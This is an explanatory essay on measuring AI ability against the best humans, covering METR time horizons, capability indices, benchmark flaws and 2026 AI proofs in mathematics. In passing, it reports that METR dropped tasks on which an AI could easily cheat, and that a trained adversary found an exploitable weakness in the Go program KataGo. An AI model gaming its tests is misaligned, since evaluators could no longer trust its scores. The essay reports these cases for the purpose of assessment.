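Other results from the same year show that a perfect Olympiad score could not distinguish a model still behind the best mathematicians from one about to solve a problem they had not. *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) reported that in June 2026, before the Olympiad, leading models fell short of top mathematicians on First Proof, a research-level test. By the autumn, after the Olympiad, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

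Examiners can raise a test's ceiling by writing harder questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, which covers mathematics, the sciences and the humanities at graduate level or above. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers first tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This filtering meant that scores had to be low when the exam came out in early 2025, and GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 percent. An AI that outscored every person on an exam this broad would have crossed, at most, the any-individual threshold.

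### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures a task's difficulty by how many hours it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's *50% time horizon* as the length, in human working time, of tasks the AI has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and records the successes. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones. One way to write it is

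$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $p(t)$ is the AI's chance of success, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, whatever $\beta$ is. Suppose that $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1. The AI then has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

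A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

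The choice of tasks also affects the results. In January 2026, METR replaced its 170 tasks with an improved set of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model hadn't changed. METR also moved its tests to new software, but it attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise.

METR can locate the point where an AI starts to fail only if its test includes tasks that the AI can't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimates for the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its horizon at between 5 and 66 hours, Understanding AI reported. Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model with a horizon above 16 hours. According to The Decoder, only five tasks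 are that long, and METR gives no precise estimates above that point. Developers have released several stronger models since.

Adding longer tasks is hard. METR and the research group Epoch AI built a new set of tasks called MirrorCode, but a METR employee quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thought that AI had partly mastered it before it was finished. According to the same post, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs without help in one MirrorCode task. Epoch thought this work would take an engineer weeks.

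Even with unlimited money, METR couldn't use this method for tasks that nobody can complete, because it times each task by the people who complete it. Nobody proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, for example, so there's no sensible number of human hours to assign to it. The time horizon also leaves out quality. A task counts as done or not done, so an AI gets no extra credit for a solution that is far better than any person's.

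### Capability indices

When models have taken different tests, a *capability index* puts them on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for an index of mathematical ability. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Exam boards have long used this approach, called item response theory, to compare students who took different tests. Epoch's main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses much the same method but with whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

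On a question with difficulty 0 and $a = 1$, a model with ability 1 is right 73 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for ability 3, 99.3 percent for ability 5 and 99.8 percent for ability 6. The last two models differ by a full unit of ability but only half a point in score, which noise can easily hide. But on a question with difficulty 5, they score 50 and 73 percent. As long as some models take both the easy and the hard tests, the index can link the tests, so it keeps working after any single benchmark becomes too easy to separate the best models. Genewein and colleagues call this benchmark stitching and consider it a sound basis for extrapolating capabilities.

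Epoch AI's index still depends on someone writing harder tests. Its units are also arbitrary, because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scales every other score to match. The first GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162, with a 90 percent interval from 159 to 166. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 are both within a point of Fable 5, so the index can't rank the three.

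The ECI scale doesn't include people, so no score corresponds to Carlsen, a Nobel laureate or an average adult. This is a bigger problem for anyone asking about the smartest human. Epoch could in principle give people the same benchmarks and estimate their abilities with the same equations. But the equations use one number to describe each test-taker's ability, which works badly for a specialist.

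### A battery of human ability tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's test scores vary together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the test covers ten of them, each worth 10 percent of the total score.

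| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The models scored zero on memory storage because they failed tasks most people would find easy, such as recalling what yesterday's conversation was about or summarising the end of a story read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving models enormous amounts of text to reread each time, which is expensive and fails for work that builds up over weeks.

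GPT-5 is now well over a year old, and a current model would probably score higher. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website. The battery describes kinds of task rather than specific questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders could reach different totals.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the battery specifies precisely which humans an AI is compared with, unlike most definitions of AGI. But its definition is ambiguous about whether an AI may wait for instructions or has to act on its own initiative, the paper notes.

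Like the Olympiad, the battery has a ceiling that prevents it from measuring the thresholds above AGI. Its maximum score, 100 percent, describes a highly proficient, well-educated person. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis could score no higher in that subject, despite being a far better mathematician.

### Faults that most tests share

A test can also mismeasure a model that scores well below the maximum. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, asks models to fix real bugs reported in public software projects and runs automatic checks on the results. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

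The two faults make each other worse. Suppose the checks on 5 percent of the problems accept only one of several correct repairs. A superb programmer who had never seen the problems would score a little over 95 percent, so a model that scores 99 percent has probably remembered the repairs those checks accept. Near the top of such a test, a higher score may reflect better memory of the answers.

Rewording the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, can catch models that have memorised the originals. Faulty scoring takes more work to find. When METR revised its 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an AI could easily cheat. METR is among the more careful testers, so benchmarks that nobody has audited are likely to have more of these problems.

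#### Missing experts and unequal conditions

Tests rarely compare AI with the best people in the world. METR's human testers are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most attended leading universities. But they average about five years of relevant experience, and they start each task without prior knowledge of the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and thinks that a professional who already knew the project would often be faster. An AI that matches these testers has therefore matched a capable newcomer. Testing against the best engineers is difficult because they are few, busy and expensive, and even a tester who recruited three of them would have a very small sample.

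Humans and models also seldom get equal time and money, which can bias the comparison in either direction. Olympiad contestants work alone with pen and paper in two sessions of four and a half hours, while a company can run many copies of a model at once, and a score of 42 doesn't show how much computing power was used. But OpenAI's model needed 88 hours for its Millennium Prize problem, so it would have failed a test with a one-hour limit. Epoch's index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, reflects performance under tight limits, since models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That may be a fair test of skill under pressure, but companies don't use their best models under such limits.

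#### Which tasks get into the test

Testers like tasks that a computer can grade, because grading thousands of answers by hand is slow. These tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so developers give AI the most practice at the work that tests cover best. Epoch AI makes this caveat about its own findings, which come mostly from programming and mathematics. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, which can miss problems such as code that is hard to maintain.

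This makes AI look closer to the best humans than it is across all work. Other tests make it look further behind, because their designers look for things that AI does badly. ARC-AGI-3 puts the test-taker in an unfamiliar interactive environment and gives no instructions, so they have to work out the rules. People solved all of it and leading models scored under 1 percent when it launched in March 2026, according to Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. The next models did little better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Those models are now several releases old, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do today. They do show that in the same spring, AI could look much better or much worse than people depending on who chose the tasks.

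### Is one number justified?

A single score for intelligence makes some sense for people because a person's result on one mental test helps predict their results on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests. An employer who learns that an applicant is excellent at physics can reasonably guess that the applicant also reads well and can remember a conversation from the day before.

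*AI Evaluation (2014)* distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which researchers infer from patterns of results across many tasks. Psychologists inferred general intelligence from such a pattern in people, but that doesn't establish whether AI models show the same pattern.

Many AI abilities seem to improve together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many different capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in pre-training. If most abilities grow with computing power, a model that beats another on one benchmark will usually beat it on others too. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on this pattern.

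But correlation across models is little help in comparing any one model with a person. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size can't be used to compare a child's reading with an adult's. Similarly, larger and newer models may improve at everything and still have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no human has. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. If a person had that profile, their average of 57 percent wouldn't help anyone decide what work to give them.

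The pattern among models also has exceptions. Of the four measures Epoch examined, three showed faster progress after reasoning models arrived, but the one based on WeirdML did not. Epoch suggests this is because developers hadn't trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, though it also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the figure given as a model's time horizon applies only to a certain kind of software work.

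Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total score can hide a serious weakness. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its performance, but they calculate the total by adding ten scores together. In their own example, a system with no long-term memory could still score 90 percent overall, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. A geometric mean would go to the other extreme and give GPT-5 a zero overall, because it scored zero on at least one ability.

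A single score is therefore good enough for ranking AI models against each other, and it may also work for tracking their progress over time, but it is weak evidence that an AI has passed any person. Whether an AI had met the any-individual threshold would depend on the weights used in the score, and the best-in-every-field threshold requires a separate result for each field.

### Tests without a human ceiling

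An open problem is one that nobody has solved, so there is no human score to match. An AI that solves one has done something people had not managed, and the solution can't have been in its training data unless somebody had already found it and nobody had noticed. AI has now solved several famous open problems in mathematics.

These successes are stronger evidence than any exam result, but they are hard to turn into a measurement because some problems have received far more effort than others. Thousands of mathematicians had worked on or around the Riemann hypothesis, while some problems remain open because only a few people have tried them, and only briefly. Solving a heavily studied problem shows that an AI outdid a whole field, but solving a neglected one may show only that it had the time. Companies also tend to announce the problems their models solved and not the ones they failed to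 solve. Ten solutions in twelve attempts would be a much greater achievement than ten in ten thousand. A fairer test would fix the list of problems in advance, record how much effort people had put into each, and publish the failures.

Mathematical results are also easier to check than results in most fields. A proof-checking program can confirm a proof too tedious for any person to follow, and it doesn't need to be as capable as the AI that wrote the proof. A new treatment for heart disease needs a trial that may take years, and historians have to judge whether a new interpretation of the French Revolution is convincing.

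Demis Hassabis has suggested a test that uses an old problem instead. The idea is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Most of the ingredients were known by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and had realised that gravity and acceleration feel the same. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had measured a small drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds a century, that Newton's theory couldn't explain.

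The examiners would know what a right answer looks like. The model's theory should produce those 43 arcseconds and predict that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice the figure Einstein published in 1911. A company could let the model propose a million theories, so the model would also need some way to pick out the right one without hindsight. The best check available in 1911 was the orbit of Mercury.

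Running the test properly would be difficult. One scanned book with a wrong date or a modern introduction could reveal the answer. The question could also reveal too much. Asking for a theory in which matter curves space and time gives the model the central idea, and even telling it to work on gravity hints at where a breakthrough was possible. Far less text existed by 1911 than modern models are trained on, so the model might fail simply because it had too little to learn from.

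Hassabis proposes this as a test for AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The standard is much higher than matching the median person, since only one person in history has passed. But the test covers only one problem in one field, and an AI that passed would have shown that it could equal Einstein on that problem, not that it could surpass him. To find out whether it could, physicists would have to ask it for a theory they don't have, such as one that reconciles general relativity with quantum mechanics, and then wait for experimental evidence.

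## Where AI has passed the best humans and where it has not

Board games give the clearest record of AI overtaking the best humans, because each game has a winner and nobody has to judge the moves.

### Chess and Go

Chess programs took about 30 years to go from club level to beating the world champion. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played in local tournaments at the level of an ordinary club player. The Scottish master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. Programs reached master strength in the early 1980s and first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a year after losing to him.

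Go programs stayed weak for longer than chess programs, then improved much faster. A turn in Go offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program can't look far ahead by trying them all, and nobody could write a good rule for judging who was winning. In 1998 a strong amateur gave one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and still won. Programs reached the level of a good club player around 2009, using a method that judged positions by playing out thousands of random games. DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one. Programs had gone from club player to champion in about seven years. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

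In chess, a person with a machine could still beat a machine alone for probably 10 to 20 years after 1997. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at noticing when their programs disagreed and working out which one to trust. This skill became less useful as the programs improved. Correspondence players today can consult engines for days over each move, and nearly all their games are draws, so any human contribution rarely shows in the results. Go had almost no period when a person with a program had an edge over a program alone, because programs were already far stronger than professionals by the time professionals could run them at home.

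A program that beats every champion can have a weakness that a beginner wouldn't. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. Researchers had trained another program to exploit KataGo's mistakes, and its games showed that KataGo often failed to protect a ring-shaped group of its stones when an opponent slowly encircled it. Pelrine learned the tactic and used it without a computer's help. So whether KataGo is better than the best humans depends on whether they are allowed to study it for weaknesses first.

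### Navier-Stokes and the October results

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth under these equations, or whether they sometimes break down, for example by predicting an infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations can break down in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the proof to 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The proof also exists in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

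According to OpenAI, in the 88 hours before they had a proof, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that OpenAI's whole effort, which included attempts at other famous problems, would have cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra. Navier-Stokes alone would have cost about $6.5 million, based on its share of the tokens. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. A few hundred specialists could work that many hours in a year or two, and mathematicians had had 90 years, so the amount of labour probably doesn't explain the result.

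People did more than choose the problem. OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough in August. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work, but Willison quotes it as admitting that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Even without any data, the rumour gave OpenAI reason to believe that a very expensive search was likely to find something, which earlier mathematicians never knew. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that in November Buckmaster, Alpöge and Claude proved a harder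 version, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and this time people did much less of the work. OpenAI says a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost every result (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

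They also report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. It fully solved about 6 percent of them. Each published result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, each full solution cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000, less than a mathematician earns in a few months.

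One of the solved problems is whether an algorithm could take any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, and determine whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. To extend the proof to fractions, they looked for a particular kind of formula that would pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but could not find one. The model proved, without such a formula, that no algorithm can do this for fractions either.

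### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for roughly how many there are below any number $x$. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the formula can be from the true count. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, and the inputs for which the function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis puts every one of them at exactly one half. If no zero has a real part above $\theta$, then

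$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \lesssim x^{\theta},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is the formula's estimate, and the symbol $\lesssim$ means that smaller factors are left out.

Before October nobody had proved this for any $\theta$ below 1. One of OpenAI's October papers proved it for 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called this a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the full Riemann hypothesis, which would lower $\theta$ to 1/2. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. The October result limits the error to roughly $10^{21}$, about 5 percent of the count, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly $10^{12}$, about one part in 18 billion.

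On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with an internal version of Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and found a setting in the real problem where the same combination might work. Claude then "far outpaced" him. An older proof of a similar statement used a step that seemed to have no equivalent for whole numbers. Claude's most surprising suggestion was to imitate that step with a very long chain of operations, about $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge's timeline of the work starts with OpenAI's announcement of 6 October, so a rival company's AI contributed too.

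Romero reports that the mathematician Steven Strogatz described the partnership as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". It resembles the 2005 chess tournament where people and machines did better together. But AI's share of mathematical discoveries seems to be rising much faster than it did in chess. OpenAI's October model solved hundreds of problems with almost no guidance, only weeks after OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 agents at a single problem.

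The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a library of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that develop Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). There was no version that people could read, and an attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, objected that mathematics is about why something is true, which the proof doesn't explain. People have begun to explain it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

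### Exotic spheres and the wider count

An exotic sphere has the same shape as an ordinary sphere if stretching and bending are allowed, but every way of matching the two point for point leaves a crease somewhere. Mathematicians say that the two match continuously but not smoothly. John Milnor found the first exotic spheres in 1956, in seven dimensions. The smooth Poincaré conjecture was that there are none in four dimensions.

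An internal OpenAI model has disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exotic four-dimensional spheres, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). The model's six papers are dated 4 December, and it proved the main result in Lean. People had posed the question and developed much of the theory around it. For example, Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that any four-dimensional space with certain basic properties of a sphere matches the sphere continuously. But people had tried for decades without finding one that didn't match it smoothly.

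These are the most famous results of an unusual half-year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Some of the solutions came from AI alone and others from people with a lot of AI help. The count doesn't include the exotic-sphere papers, which are dated two days after it came out.

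A ranked list includes the problems that remain unsolved, unlike a company's selection of successes. It favours famous problems, which attract the most mentions and computing power, but these have also attracted the most human effort. AI has quickly solved some that whole research fields had failed to solve for decades, and a panel could use this kind of indirect evidence to judge the collective threshold. But AI still fails on most of the problems it attempts, and it had decades of human papers to build on.

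### What the mathematical results show

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that even complete automation of proof would leave the deepest parts of mathematics to people. Calculators took over the arithmetic that once filled much of mathematicians' working lives, and software later took over much of the routine work of algebra. Ord expects proof to be automated too, but thinks people will still have the harder work of asking good questions and opening new fields, as the inventors of probability theory did in the 17th century.

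Ord argues that interesting questions are hard to find by searching because there are so many possible ones. The statements that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but chose statements at random, would almost certainly not reach an interesting one before the stars burned out. Being able to recognise an interesting question instantly would not solve the problem, because the machine would still have to check them one by one. Human mathematicians somehow go almost straight to the good ones. Nobody has a good test of this skill, so developers have no obvious way to reward it in training.

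Ord adds that a yes-or-no question contains nearly all the information in its answer. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them. This shows that questions matter, but not that they are harder to come up with than proofs. A pointless question of the same length contains as many bits, and Riemann asked his question in 1859, while the proof took 167 years. Mathematics also has thousands of unanswered questions, so AI could keep making discoveries for a long time before it needed to ask its own.

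Ord's point about new fields is stronger. He notes that curved geometry and fractals needed almost no advanced mathematics. Someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, yet it took about 2,000 years for anyone to think of them. Finding proofs faster might not have helped, because nobody had stated the problems yet.

Ord wrote the essay on 23 August, before the Navier-Stokes and Riemann proofs, and found very little evidence that AI could ask good questions or open new fields. The later results give some evidence about asking questions, because every long proof involves choosing which smaller statements to aim for, and a bad choice can waste years. Claude made such a choice when it suggested the long chain, but Alpöge chose the setting in which the chain worked. None of the results gives much evidence about opening new fields, because people had already posed the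 main problems.

#### Old ideas in new places

Many of the October proofs seem to have succeeded by joining existing ideas. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the 7/8 result describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, in solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Finding an unexpected use for an old idea is more than mere recombination, and it is a large part of what people admire in human mathematicians too, but it is different from inventing a new field such as probability theory.

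Patel accepts most of Ord's description but draws the opposite conclusion. If AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem without asking deep questions, it may not need to ask them to transform other subjects, above all AI research. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. AI companies mostly want to know which changes make a model better, and an engineer can use a method that works without knowing why. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many of its parts were already known. A patient searcher with a wide knowledge of the literature might have put them together.

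This is a good reply to the claim that AI must match the greatest mathematicians before it can speed up AI research. It is weaker support for the prediction that AI will succeed in AI research as it has in mathematics. Lean can check a proof cheaply and conclusively, while a new training method may look good on a small model and fail on a large one, and each large test uses so much computing power that an AI can't try as many ideas.

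#### Counterexamples

Another argument for discounting the results is that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a claim about every case, and a machine can search for one without tiring. Patel thinks AI has progressed more in this kind of work. Two of the most famous results are of this kind. The Navier-Stokes proof produces a flow that breaks down, and the exotic spheres refute a conjecture that there were none.

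The wider figures don't support the claim. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release is similar, with 78 counterexamples among 372 problems, or 21 percent. The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem of all, required a proof about infinitely many zeros. Finding a counterexample can also be harder than it sounds. Checking a few million numbers might refute a simple conjecture about whole numbers, but identifying an exotic sphere requires a proof that none of the infinitely many ways to match it with the ordinary sphere is smooth.

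Whether AI has passed people at finding proofs is a separate question from how much the proofs are worth. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the papers' new ideas could do many new things with them, some of them practical. AI currently produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, so someone, or some later AI, still has to understand the ideas and put them to use.

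### Where AI falls short

Programming is the ordinary job most like mathematics, because a computer can run the code and check the result. It is also the job where the gap between solving a stated problem and doing the whole job is easiest to measure. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes to software on whether the people who maintain the project would accept them. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest in its comparison. Maintainers would therefore reject about half the changes written by a leading public model. They also reject plenty of human work, so this doesn't prove that the model is worse than the best programmers, but an expert whose changes needed redoing half the time would not be much help on a busy project.

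Demirer, Musolff and Yang found an even larger gap between writing code and finishing software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that writing code takes up a share $c$ of the work behind each release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then increase by a factor of

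$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/2.8}.$$

This equals 1.3 when $c$ is about 0.36. So the figures make sense if about a third of the work is writing code, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it, reviewing it and dealing with users. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. Among other explanations, developers may use AI to write a lot of code they never needed, which would increase activity without helping anyone.

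AI also makes mistakes that a careful clerk would not. Before the November 2026 US elections, a non-profit asked seven chatbots about voting logistics, such as where and when to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reports that 14 percent of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. A few weeks later, another version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit got comparable results on the ordinary website. Voting rules differ from place to place and change often, so even a very capable model can still be wrong if it relies on an outdated source.

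#### Unfamiliar tasks, memory and long writing

Leading models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in the spring of 2026, though the scoring makes the gap look a little worse than it is. Full marks require finishing the games about as efficiently as people do, so a system that wins after hundreds of pointless moves gets little credit. Needing that many moves is still a real weakness, because someone starting a new job can't learn it by trying everything.

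Many experts depend on what they have learned over years. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of ability tests. Written notes can replace some long-term memory. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier-Stokes problem, and they didn't need to remember anything for longer than a few days. Notes work well in mathematics because mathematicians can write down nearly everything important. They are probably less useful to diplomats or surgeons, who would struggle to write down most of what they have learned in 20 years of practice.

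AI is also weak at long explanatory writing, at least in extreme cases. The system that produced the 250,000 pages on the Riemann hypothesis could write a correct proof but couldn't identify which parts mattered to the reader. Explaining 17 million lines of code is far harder than most writing, so this failure may not be strong evidence about how well AI would write an ordinary book. Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler soon. But lawyers, historians and scientists have to decide what to leave out, and models get no practice at that from a proof checker.

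### Can uneven abilities catch up quickly?

Researchers often call AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that a model can excel at one task and do poorly at another that looks easier. Before the autumn results, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed this in an Epoch AI interview titled *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Jaggedness matters little for the any-individual threshold, because very high scores in some fields can make up for low ones elsewhere, but AI crosses the best-in-every-field threshold only when it has caught up in its worst field.

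Suppose there are 100 fields, and AI has a 95 percent chance of matching the best person in each one by 2030. If the fields are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all 100 is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. Allowing up to five exceptions raises the chance to about 62 percent. The word "virtually" in "virtually every field" can therefore change a forecast more than years of progress would. The fields are not really independent, though. If a single advance would decide the outcome in all of them, the chance of success in every field would be close to 95 percent.

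The reasons AI is behind matter because some gaps are easier to close than others. Some have separate causes and fairly simple remedies. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling hours needs to check an official website, and Microsoft said it had already improved its chatbot's election answers. AI code that maintainers reject could improve much as AI's mathematics did, if developers can turn the maintainers' standards into a reward for training. But weak long-term learning could hold AI back in dozens of fields at once. Fixing it might close many of the gaps together. Until then, AI could keep setting records in mathematics without getting much closer to the threshold of being best in every field.

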